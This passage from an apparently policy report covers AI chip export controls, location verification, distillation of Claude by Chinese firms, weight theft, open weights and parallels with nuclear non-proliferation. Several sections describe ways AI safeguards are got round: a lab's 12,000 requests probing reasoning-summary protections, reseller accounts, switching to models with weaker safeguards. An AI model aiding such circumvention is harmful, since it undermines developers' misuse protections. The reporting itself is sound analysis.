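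Grunewald, Fist and others have therefore proposed that chips should help to prove their own location. For example, a trusted computer in Singapore could send a random number to a chip, which would sign it with a secret key stored inside the chip and send it back. The computer would then check the signature and time the reply. If the round trip took a hundredth of a second, the chip could be no more than 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light, which covers 3,000 kilometres in that time. That would rule out the Chinese mainland, which is more than 2,000 kilometres from Singapore.

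A smuggler can delay the chip's reply but can't speed it up. To cheat, they would have to extract the chip's secret key and answer from another computer near Singapore, which should be difficult if the chip is well designed. If they disconnected the chip from the internet, it would miss its check, giving inspectors a reason to visit that warehouse first. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case would have failed the check because they had no working chips to reply.

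The Chip Security Act, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require some form of location verification for exported AI chips. Nvidia opposed building remote controls into its products, arguing that hackers could exploit any hidden way in. This is a good objection to a "kill switch" that could disable a chip remotely, but it applies less to a location check, which only needs the chip to answer a message. But customers may not trust that distinction. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in a chip it had designed for China, and Nvidia denied that its chips contained any back doors.

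By December 2025 Nvidia had developed software that could estimate a chip's location, and it planned to make installation optional. Honest data centres could use the software to keep track of their equipment, but a company buying chips to resell in China would not install it. Requiring installation as a condition of sale would solve that problem for new chips. Most chips already in China would remain untracked, since their owners have no reason to install the software.

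Location checks also wouldn't detect chips being rented to excluded buyers. A company in Shanghai could train a model on a chip in a Malaysian data centre, and the check would correctly show that the chip was in Malaysia. To detect the rental, BIS would need the data centre's customer records and a way to establish who really owns each customer.

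## How does AI know-how reach outsiders without any hardware?

Much of an AI model's value is in information, which can spread when someone publishes a paper, copies a file or changes jobs. The recipient still needs to own or rent chips, but running or imitating an existing model takes far fewer than developing one from scratch.

### What can leak

| What leaks | How it travels | What the recipient gains | Can anyone recall it? |
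|---|---|---|---|
| Published methods | Papers, talks, public code | The general design of a model | No |
| Unpublished training methods | Stolen documents, hacked accounts, staff who change jobs | Details that save money and failed experiments | Courts can order the return of files, but people remember what they read |
| Model weights | Theft, or publication by the developer | The complete trained model, ready to run or modify | Not once copies have spread |
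| Model outputs | Ordinary use of the model, often through resellers | Material for training an imitation | No; the developer can only cut off further use |
| Tacit skill | Hiring | Judgement about what to try and how to rescue a failing training run | No |

A newcomer can learn much of how to build an AI model from published methods alone. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, in a 2017 paper that anyone could read. Companies have since become more secretive. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size and training method, citing competition and safety.

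Model weights are the numbers set during a model's training. A trillion weights, stored at one byte each, take up about a terabyte and fit on a portable drive. Anyone who copies them can run the model without knowing how its developer made it.

### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the "student", on the outputs of a stronger one, the "teacher". A developer usually goes through these steps:

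1. Collect a large set of prompts, such as programming problems.
2. Send them to the teacher and save the answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them.
3. Discard bad answers, for example by running the code to see whether it works.
4. Train the student to reproduce the remaining answers.
5. Test the student and collect more examples where it is weak.

In the fourth step, the student assigns a probability, p, to each word of the teacher's answer in turn. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the sum of −log p over all the words, which makes the student more likely to give the teacher's answer. The developer doesn't need the teacher's weights to do this.

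AI companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) uses "illicit distillation" only for covert, industrial-scale copying without permission. A model's reasoning is especially useful to a copier, just as a worked solution teaches a pupil more than the answer alone. Anthropic therefore shows users only a summary of its Claude models' reasoning. One Chinese laboratory allegedly tried more than 12,000 requests to find ways round such protections, then used the few that worked in a larger campaign.

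### The accusations against Chinese developers

In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled its models. Anthropic published the first detailed figures a year later in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accused three Chinese companies of distillation. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a June letter to American lawmakers in which Anthropic accused Alibaba. Anthropic published further figures in September.

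| Developer | Period | Exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's count |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together | Reported February 2026 | Over 16 million, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts |
| Alibaba (June letter) | 22 April–5 June 2026 | 28.8 million, through more than 25,000 accounts |
| Alibaba (September report) | May–July 2026 | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May–July 2026 | Over 23 million |
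| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so their totals can't be added together. The counts also don't measure how much ability the developers gained. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and passed off its answers as their own models' work. Those exchanges both served customers and supplied training data.

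Anthropic competes with these companies, and outsiders cannot check its logs. The US National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI have since made similar accusations in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and judge that the Chinese government probably knew. The agencies' support makes large-scale copying harder to doubt, though some of their information presumably came from the American companies. They also call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, which is a bigger claim, because a company could copy millions of answers and still owe most of its progress to its own engineers.

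Alibaba had not responded to a request for comment in June from the Chinese newspaper Global Times. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Chen and Zhang (2026) quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said the whole industry uses distillation. He is right that distillation is widely used, but this doesn't answer the allegation that companies used false identities and stolen payment cards. In September, China threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026).

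The copying is hard to block because it is part of a larger grey market. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so resellers open accounts with foreign phone numbers and false identity documents, then relay requests for students, programmers and companies. Uren reports that they charge 70 to 90 per cent less than the official prices. They can afford this partly because they also sell records of their customers' conversations to AI developers. SenseTime allegedly bought such records. A developer that buys them gets Claude's outputs without opening an account that Anthropic could ban. MiniMax allegedly set up its own reseller through a shell company, much as Khan's network used front companies.

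Uren doubts that the American government can dismantle this market. In June it held back from blacklisting more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. But defences can make copying harder. Anthropic says Zhipu gave up trying to extract cybersecurity skills from its Fable model because the safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu then turned to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model, whose safeguards it considered weaker. Fable's safeguards did limited good while a competitor sold similar abilities with fewer restrictions.

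### How much ability transfers?

Early research suggested that distillation copied a model's style more than its abilities. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters at first thought the new models were competitive with ChatGPT, but targeted tests showed little improvement on tasks that the training examples did not cover well. The models' answers had become confident and well organised, but not much more accurate.

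Later results were better, particularly for reasoning. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported training smaller models on about 800,000 examples it had prepared with its own R1 model. One of these, based on Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition, close to R1's 79.8 per cent. The same Qwen base model reached only 47 per cent when DeepSeek trained it by large-scale trial and error instead of on those examples.

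This comparison shows that distillation can save a developer a lot of work, at least in mathematics. But DeepSeek had full access to its teacher model's reasoning, which an outsider has to extract piece by piece, and its student model was already capable. Anthropic says its experiments produced "significant uplift" with fewer exchanges than the Chinese campaigns collected, but gives no figures. If even a small share of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges were usable, Alibaba would have had more examples than DeepSeek needed.

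Anthropic also found that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning helps with both. The safeguards that make Claude refuse dangerous requests do not carry over, so the distilled model lacks them unless its developer chooses to add its own.

### Theft, hacking and hiring

The best-documented theft of AI secrets involved documents about computer systems rather than a model. Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, copied more than 2,000 confidential pages to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Meanwhile, Ding was founding an AI company in China and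 telling investors he could copy and modify Google's technology. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned.

The 2024 indictment alleged that Ding pasted the material into a note-taking program on his work laptop and converted the notes to PDFs, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Like Khan in the Netherlands, he had ordinary access to much of what he took, so security against outsiders would not have stopped him.

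On 29 January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The judge threw out part of the conviction that August, Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He upheld the theft counts but acquitted Ding of espionage because he found too little evidence of intentional collusion with the Chinese government, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble."

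In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to Ding, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing his conviction. The case proves that one employee could take many secrets over a year. It is weak evidence of a Chinese state campaign, and nobody has shown that a Chinese company built anything with the files.

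In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA models, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people kept sharing and modifying them. Also in 2023, a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details about the company's technology from employees' discussions. The New York Times, which revealed the breach in 2024, reported that the hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds its models.

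Companies publish little about how well they protect their weights, so outsiders rely on general assessments. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, identified 38 ways an attacker might steal weights, including bribing staff and breaking into the building. It defined five levels of security and concluded that resisting the most capable states would take much more investment. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced protections aimed at criminal groups and similar attackers, but did not claim they could stop the most sophisticated state programmes.

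As one safeguard, Anthropic limited how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. At one megabyte a second, a terabyte would take more than eleven days to copy, which gives security staff time to notice. The limit doesn't protect secrets that fit in a short document or in someone's memory.

A company can also hire people who know how to train good models. California, where many American laboratories are based, does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. In December 2025 the Chinese company Tencent appointed Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, as its chief AI scientist. Such moves are generally lawful if the employee takes no confidential material, but the researcher still remembers which experiments failed.

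Keeping foreigners out of American laboratories would reduce this movement, but it would also shut out many leading researchers. MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's think tank, found that 38 per cent of leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, compared with 37 per cent in the United States. Many of those who had studied in China might have worked for Chinese companies if American ones had turned them away.

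### Developers that give their weights away

Open-weight developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot do this with many of their models, and Meta and OpenAI have done it with some of theirs. No international agreement restricts the practice, so a company or government that cannot buy access to the best American models can lawfully use the best published ones. It can run them privately, and no supplier can later cut it off.

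Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. Chinese models have been about seven months behind American frontier models on average since 2023, according to the online journal Just Security. That figure compares countries, so it leaves out American open models and includes closed Chinese ones, but it is still relevant because most of the strongest open models now come from China. Neither figure includes the models that American companies keep for internal use, so the full gap is probably wider.

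Developers can also combine distillation with open release. If a Chinese developer trains a model partly on Claude's answers and then publishes its weights, some of Claude's abilities become available to people who never had access to Claude. Banning every account the developer used would not affect the published copies.

### What the law covers

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created the first US export control on model weights in January 2025. The bureau feared that advanced models would help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction and would aid cyberattacks. The control applied to closed models whose training took at least 10²⁶ mathematical operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each word fragment in the training data, so a model with 500 billion parameters would reach the threshold after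 about 33 trillion fragments.

Companies would have needed a licence to send such weights abroad. The bureau would normally have approved exports to 17 partner countries and territories and refused them elsewhere. The law firm ArentFox Schiff explains in *The Parting Blow* that the rule exempted published weights and any closed model trained with less computing than the most advanced published one. Each larger open release could therefore have freed some closed models from the control. The exemption for closed models was sensible, because restricting a model has little purpose when buyers can download one that took more computing to train. It also meant that foreign developers could weaken the American rule by publishing their own models.

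Companies never had to comply, because on 13 May 2025, two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. A year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, decided that Commerce should have submitted that announcement to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) pointed out that the control was still legally in effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also restricted rented chips, formally removed the control on 19 November 2026. The United States now controls the chips that train a frontier model, but its export control list has no specific entry for the model's weights.

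Under older rules that still apply, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, as Lawfare explains. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". The rule may cover an engineer who handles controlled weights or source code, but it is less clear that it covers a customer who types a question into an AI model.

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In response, Anthropic switched off both models for every customer, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic said the government was worried about a way round the safeguards on cybersecurity tasks. Commerce lifted the restrictions at the end of the month, DW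 reported.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the order had a sound legal basis. Customers never see the model's weights or source code, and the bureau said in 2016 that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release. Export rules also do not treat sharing a finished computer program as a deemed export, even though experts can sometimes reconstruct its source code. That weakens the argument the government could make that distillation lets customers extract the technology. This is a good reading of the existing rules, but the recent distillation campaigns give Congress a reason to consider new ones, since the copying is no longer hypothetical.

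The June order showed that export controls can sometimes work without a physical chokepoint. As Tech Policy Press notes, the weights of American frontier models usually stay on servers in the United States while customers abroad use them remotely. Anthropic could therefore cut off the whole world in a few hours, though it had no comparably quick way to exclude only foreigners. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that export controls can work only where physical chokepoints exist. That argument fits published weights much better than hosted models, because no company controls the computers that run published weights.

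Trade secret law covers documents, training methods and weights if their owner has taken reasonable steps to keep them secret. Theft carries up to ten years in prison for each count, and economic espionage up to 15. But an espionage conviction also requires proof that the thief meant to benefit a foreign government or knew that the theft would. Ding's acquittal on the espionage counts shows how hard this can be to prove.

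It is unclear whether distillation violates the federal trade secret statute, which permits reverse engineering but counts "misrepresentation" as an improper way to obtain a secret. A distiller studies answers that an AI company sells to the public, which resembles reverse engineering, but may use a false identity to get them. A court would also have to decide whether those answers reveal a secret. Even a clear ruling would be hard to enforce against a company with no staff or property in the United States.

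### Is openness leakage?

Supplier-side leakage involves controlled technology, so publishing a research paper or model weights that no government controls is not leakage. The effect can be similar, though, because an excluded buyer gains an ability that another government hoped to deny it.

Supporters of openness argue that its benefits outweigh this drawback. Open weights let university researchers examine how models work, let hospitals keep patient data on their own computers, and give smaller countries an alternative to a few American companies. In July 2024 the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency concluded that there was too little evidence to restrict open weights, and recommended monitoring their risks instead. The Trump administration's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 went further and encouraged open models, partly so that other countries would build on American technology.

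Critics reply that a developer cannot withdraw an open model that turns out to be dangerous, or ban anyone from using it. Users can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Openness helps military laboratories and criminals as much as it helps hospitals.

There is a strong case for not restricting published research and most open models, since their benefits are widespread and similar models are already available. The case is weaker for a model that testing shows could substantially help someone make a biological weapon. Withholding that model's weights would be reasonable even if it only delayed access, but the delay would end once another developer published a model with the same ability.

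## Which nuclear lessons carry over to AI, and which do not?

The nuclear record is a better guide to controlling AI chips than to controlling AI models. Advanced chips depend on a few manufacturers, so a small group of governments can restrict them. A trained model is a file that works as soon as somebody copies it onto suitable chips, and nuclear exporters never had to control anything like that.

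### How the two technologies compare

| Feature | Nuclear technology | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of each item | 6 to 59 for each dual-use good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list | 1 to 3 at many steps of chip production; many more server makers, resellers and data centres |
| Copying | Drawings are easy to copy, but engineers still have to build the machines | Anyone with a model's weights and enough chips can run it |
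| Obsolescence | Slow | Fast for chips, slower for the machines that make them |
| Lawful market | Small | Very large, with customers in every industry |
| Visibility of use | Inspectors can measure radioactive material | Large data centres are easy to find, but what they compute is not |
| Agreement on the danger | Broad on weapons, disputed on enrichment and reprocessing | Little agreement on which abilities are too dangerous |
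| Effect of a small quantity | One bomb can change a country's position | Value rises gradually with better models and more chips |

The figures in the first row come from *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Britain, by contrast, faced many potential suppliers when it tried to stop Pakistan buying inverters in 1978. It approached eleven governments, but Stewart found that it left out others, including Spain, Brazil and South Korea, whose firms could have made inverters.

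Concentration helps much less once Nvidia has sold a chip. The chips then pass through assemblers, resellers and data centres in many countries, and most of the alleged smuggling took place at this stage. The concentration may not last either. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that Chinese companies could in time match the firms that now dominate, especially as export controls give them a reason to try.

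Belfield thinks AI chips are hard to stockpile, because a company that stops buying new ones soon falls behind. Centrifuges become outdated more slowly. Iran was installing P-1 centrifuges in 2007, more than thirty years after Khan left the Netherlands with his blueprints. But even a few years' use of a chip can matter. DeepSeek trained its R1 model, released in January 2025, on H800 chips, which the United States did not restrict until October 2023, according to *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

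The large lawful market for AI chips makes suspicious orders harder to spot. A licensing officer knows what an order for centrifuge rotors is for, but an order for a thousand AI servers might come from a bank, a university or a front company. In this respect AI chips resemble the inverters that Pakistan bought in Swindon. The controls can still be narrow, because Belfield and his co-authors estimate that the most advanced AI chips make up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips.

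Nuclear inspectors can also track uranium and plutonium unusually easily because both are rare and give off radiation, according to Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. Satellite images can reveal a huge data centre, but not whether its chips are training a dangerous model or choosing advertisements. Chip controls work only if governments can check who uses the chips after the sale, detect re-exports and stop excluded customers from renting them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls themselves provide none of these abilities.

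The last row of the table is a point in favour of export controls on AI chips. AI Frontiers notes that even an old, crude bomb transforms a country's position. A nuclear control has therefore largely failed once the buyer has a working weapon. But a chip control that only halves a laboratory's supply still limits what the laboratory can do.

### Bring in every major supplier, even at the price of weaker rules

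In 1975 the nuclear exporters gave up on requiring full-scope safeguards to keep France in their group. The veto they gave France helped delay that requirement until 1992.

The United States made a similar bargain over chipmaking equipment in 2023, when the Netherlands and Japan agreed to control some of it under weaker rules than the American ones. Kevin Wolf, a former American export control official, warned the Senate that Dutch and Japanese companies could still sell goods and services to China that their American competitors could not. But both governments joined, and China had no other source for ASML's best machines.

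The MATCH Act, which senators from both parties introduced in April 2026, would give the US government 150 days to assess whether allies match its own restrictions on selling and servicing chipmaking equipment. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to equipment from those countries, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not have its policies dictated to it". The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise", according to Chen's *US bid to extend China tech curbs* (2026).

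Five other EU governments, including Germany and France, backed the Dutch at a meeting on 30 November. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) quotes the EU's trade chief, Maroš Šefčovič, as saying that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". Chinese state media have an interest in playing up this quarrel, but the ministers made their objections openly.

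American rules now reach foreign goods made with American technology, a power the United States had no equivalent of over France in 1975. Since December 2024, these rules have covered foreign chipmaking equipment that contains any chip of American origin, which CSIS calculates includes effectively every chip on earth. But the United States would still need Dutch officials to stop a shipment from leaving a Dutch port, and they are more likely to do so under a rule their own government chose.

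A group can also be too inclusive. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods, includes Russia and decides by consensus. CSIS found that adding an item to its lists can take up to three years even in favourable circumstances. Its founding document also rules out controls aimed at any particular state, such as the American chip controls.

The nuclear lesson therefore applies to the few economies that make things nobody else can. These are the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, plus Germany, which makes key parts. It is worth accepting weak rules to get them to join, as long as none of them can veto stronger ones. Baker found that all the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones, so a modest start does little harm if the members can build on it.

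### What allies could control today

CSIS compared American export control law in early 2025 with that of the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

| Type of control | United States | Allies |
|---|---|---|
| Listing chips and chipmaking equipment | Yes | Yes, all five |
| Naming companies that need a licence to buy | Yes, through the Entity List | Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have narrower powers; EU countries have to use sanctions |
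| Restricting unlisted goods by their use | Weapons, and making advanced chips in China | Mainly weapons of mass destruction and military uses |
| Restricting services by the country's own citizens and firms | Weapons, and making advanced chips in China | Only weapons of mass destruction, under export control law |
| Restricting foreign-made goods abroad | Yes | No meaningful equivalent |

All five could therefore list AI chips and the machines that make them without waiting for an international group to agree. The Netherlands did this for chipmaking equipment in June 2023, using an article of the EU's dual-use regulation that lets member states control unlisted goods on public security grounds. Germany could use the same article. Japan used a 1949 trade law to require licences for 23 types of equipment.

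None of them could copy the whole American system under its existing export law. The last row of the table matters because a company can move production abroad to avoid its own government's list. In 2019 Japan began requiring individual licences for certain chipmaking chemicals sold to South Korea. Japanese firms lawfully moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries, which greatly weakened the measure.

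South Korea and Taiwan have partly filled the gap in controls on services by using other laws to stop companies and citizens from taking chip technology to China. CSIS concludes that a lack of legal powers cannot fully explain why the Netherlands and Japan were slow to act in 2023. Both used laws they already had, so their reluctance, or poor American diplomacy, must account for some of the delay.

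### Control parts and services as well as finished goods

Pakistan built its enrichment plant from parts that no control list covered, and Khan's network later sold Libya training as well as machines. Chip controls began with a similar weakness. According to CSIS, before October 2022 Chinese firms obtained controlled American chipmaking equipment, components and spare parts without a licence by going through foreign partners. The Dutch and Japanese controls of 2023 also left out goods used to make chipmaking equipment in China, so a Chinese company that could not buy a finished machine could still buy some of what it needed to build one.

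Services matter even more for chips than for centrifuges. A lithography machine needs specialist maintenance and regular replacement parts, so its maker keeps some influence over the customer for years after the sale. The United States already bars its citizens from supporting advanced chip production in China without a licence. To do so, it had to argue that such work could support weapons of mass destruction, a reading of the law that its allies do not share. The American rule of November 2026 restricts another service, renting out chips.

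British trade officials objected to controlling inverters because ordinary factories used them. The same objection applies to many chipmaking parts. Controls also encourage buyers to find substitutes. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) cites DeepSeek, which released a strong and cheap model despite restrictions on its access to chips, and Huawei, which released an advanced phone in 2023 despite controls on 5G technology.

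These examples show that controls don't stop a capable company from making progress. But Chatham House accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, and an efficient developer would presumably do even better with more chips. So there is still a case for controlling parts and services, provided governments choose parts that few companies make and that have few other uses.

### Give transit countries a law and a reason to enforce it

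When Dubai tightened its controls, some of the traffic moved to Malaysia. Malaysia passed a strict law in 2010 but still appears in the chip-smuggling cases. A transit country earns money from trade and bears little of the harm when goods are diverted, so a law on its own may change little.

Exporters of AI chips have something to offer in return for compliance, because data centre operators want each new generation. The Biden administration's diffusion rule of January 2025 divided the world into three groups. Close allies faced almost no restrictions, and arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia could not buy the chips. A large middle group could import most chips but faced extra scrutiny, and eventually a ban, for very large computing clusters (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). In principle, a country in the middle group had something to gain by showing that its chips stayed in the country.

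The Trump administration dropped that system. Its November 2026 rule requires exporters to get a licence to supply a Malaysian company, no matter how well Malaysia enforces its law.

Belfield instead proposes tracking advanced chips through a registry. Six companies (Nvidia, its manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) could report enough sales and transfers to start it. The registry would record each chip's successive owners, and the last recorded owner would be held responsible if the chip disappeared. Honest buyers might welcome this. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that many chip users in countries under suspicion would like a reliable way to prove that they comply.

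Such schemes would still rank countries by how far the United States trusts them, and developing countries objected to similar treatment by the nuclear suppliers. Belfield expects that the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia could resent limits on their imports. They could also turn to Huawei once it has chips to spare. The lesson about transit countries carries over to AI, but American policy currently neglects half of it.

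### Keep suppliers exchanging information between crises

Stewart records that in June 1975 British officials saw that the nuclear suppliers needed a permanent way to meet, and suggested Vienna so that the IAEA could take part. The suppliers created no such arrangement, and the long gap in their meetings slowed controls on dual-use goods.

Like-minded governments try to align their chip controls outside the official lists through an informal effort known as "Wassenaar minus one". They may have less need for the refusal notices that nuclear suppliers exchange, because ASML has no competitor for its most advanced chipmaking machines.

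Warnings about buyers would be more useful among server makers, resellers and data centres. A shared list of refused buyers might have closed the reported four-month gap between the server maker's decision to drop Megaspeed and Nvidia's. But companies would need legal protection to share information about their customers, and smugglers could get around the list by registering new companies.

Governments also have reasons to withhold information, as Britain did about Pakistan's inverters and the CIA did about Libya's purchases. Members can avoid much of this problem by sharing the names of refused buyers without explaining how they learned about them.

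China and the United States agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The channel could help in an emergency, but it can't replace a suppliers' group, because the American chip controls are aimed at China.

### Settle existing contracts before admitting a new member

When the nuclear suppliers adopted full-scope safeguards in 1992, they let members honour existing contracts. British officials recorded a "presumption that they will be brought into line as soon as possible", but their summary gave no deadline. China used this exemption for one Pakistani reactor when it joined in 2004, and later stretched it to cover two more.

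Chinese chipmakers took advantage of a similar delay in 2023. The Netherlands and Japan announced their controls in March, but Japan did not enforce them until July and the Netherlands until September. China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, and most of it came from those two countries. The sales were legal, and the machines will keep making chips for years.

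A new member could instead list its outstanding contracts, with quantities and end dates, and agree that nothing signed after the talks began would be exempt. The list should include maintenance contracts, since they can keep a restricted machine running long after delivery. The American rule on rented chips is stricter than the nuclear precedent because it sets a deadline for licensing existing services.

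However, a supplier may refuse to join if it has to break its contracts. France asked for an exemption in 1975 and might well have stayed out without one. Exemptions for chips do less lasting damage than exemptions for reactors, because chips age quickly. It would be reasonable to let a new member complete a fixed delivery of chips, but not keep an open-ended agreement on equipment or servicing.

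### Nuclear-style institutions for AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history to recommend AI policy. Many discuss the IAEA as a model for an international AI body. Others propose an equivalent of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under one such proposal, "Chips for Peace", members would regulate their most advanced AI, share the benefits widely and withhold essential inputs from countries that did not join.

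Belfield combines the two ideas. An International AI Agency would set safety standards, monitor the largest training projects and help members benefit from AI. A Secure Chips Agreement would bar members from exporting large quantities of advanced chips to any country the agency had not found compliant. Belfield concludes from nuclear history that inspection and export rules reinforce each other, as the IAEA and the treaty do, and that building such a system takes patience, since the IAEA's model agreement on full-scope inspections came thirteen years after its founding.

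*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, relies more heavily on export controls. It compares AI chips to the fissile material in a bomb, cites the Nuclear Suppliers Group as a model, and credits such controls with helping to make disasters from weapons of mass destruction rare. That claim is hard to verify, because alliances and threats of sanctions also held governments back.

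*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers controls on the ideas behind AI as well as the hardware. It cites the American "born secret" doctrine, under which information about nuclear weapon design is classified from the moment someone produces it. It also cites the Wassenaar Arrangement's 2013 decision to list "intrusion software", the closest precedent for multilateral export controls on a type of program. Neither precedent is very encouraging. Soviet spies obtained American bomb secrets in the 1940s despite wartime security. In AI, researchers have already published much of what a newcomer needs to build a model.

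The Non-Proliferation Treaty also offered members something in return for restraint. SIPRI (2025) describes a "delicate balance" between disarmament, preventing the spread of weapons and sharing peaceful technology. An AI agreement that only withheld chips would give excluded countries little reason to cooperate. The agency Belfield proposes would share benefits for this reason, though he leaves open how much computing power members would give up.

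### What historians and other critics reply

Elisabeth Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, warns against treating the agency as a blueprint. In her account, Eisenhower proposed it partly to claim leadership and to make nuclear technology respectable despite its risks. Governments then adopted the instruments they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones (Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*). The suppliers' bargain of 1975 fits this description. Proposals that start with a strong agency therefore assume the result of decades of negotiation without explaining how to reach it.

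Klyman and Piliero (2024), who also criticize the analogy, argue in *AI and the A-bomb* that nuclear technology has hard lines between peaceful and military use, while the same AI system can help to design a medicine or a nerve agent. Röhrlich replies that most nuclear crises were disputes about where the line lay. India's "peaceful nuclear explosion" and the long argument over enrichment plants support her. Like AI now, nuclear technology lacked clear lines until governments negotiated some.

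Klyman and Piliero are more convincing about copying and private industry. By their count, companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two. They want governments to restrict conduct as well as technology, and cite a Cold War agreement on naval incidents as a model for giving notice of large training runs. AI Frontiers likewise prefers standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. These proposals suit ordinary commercial AI, but a standard for careful use would not stop a buyer who intends harm.

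Hatz answers the critics that an analogy can be useful even where it fails, because finding out why a nuclear policy would not work for AI teaches us something. That is a fair reason to study the history but a weaker one for copying the institutions, and Hatz notes that many of the works reviewed reject direct copying too.

### Who would be the outside supplier?

If the United States and its allies made an agreement without China, China would be the main outside supplier, and a stronger one than it was in the nuclear trade of the 1980s. Chinese developers already publish many of the best open-weight models, so the agreement could not keep models of that quality from excluded buyers. The agreement could restrict chips for longer, because Huawei has had few to export.

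China could also put pressure on the members. Since 2020 it has passed at least five laws that strengthen its economic weapons, and it can now apply export controls to particular countries and to goods outside its territory. Its ambassador to the Netherlands warned in 2022 that China "won't just swallow" Dutch cooperation with American controls. Beijing could also use these laws to police its own exporters, whereas in the 1980s its departments sold nuclear goods with little coordination.

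The Soviet Union helped found the Nuclear Suppliers Group and supported stricter safeguards than France would accept, which offers a precedent for an agreement that includes China. But the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep the bomb from other countries. Today's chip controls are meant to hold back China itself, and a government is unlikely to join a group meant to hold it back. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve the American lead, according to one of the works Hatz reviews.

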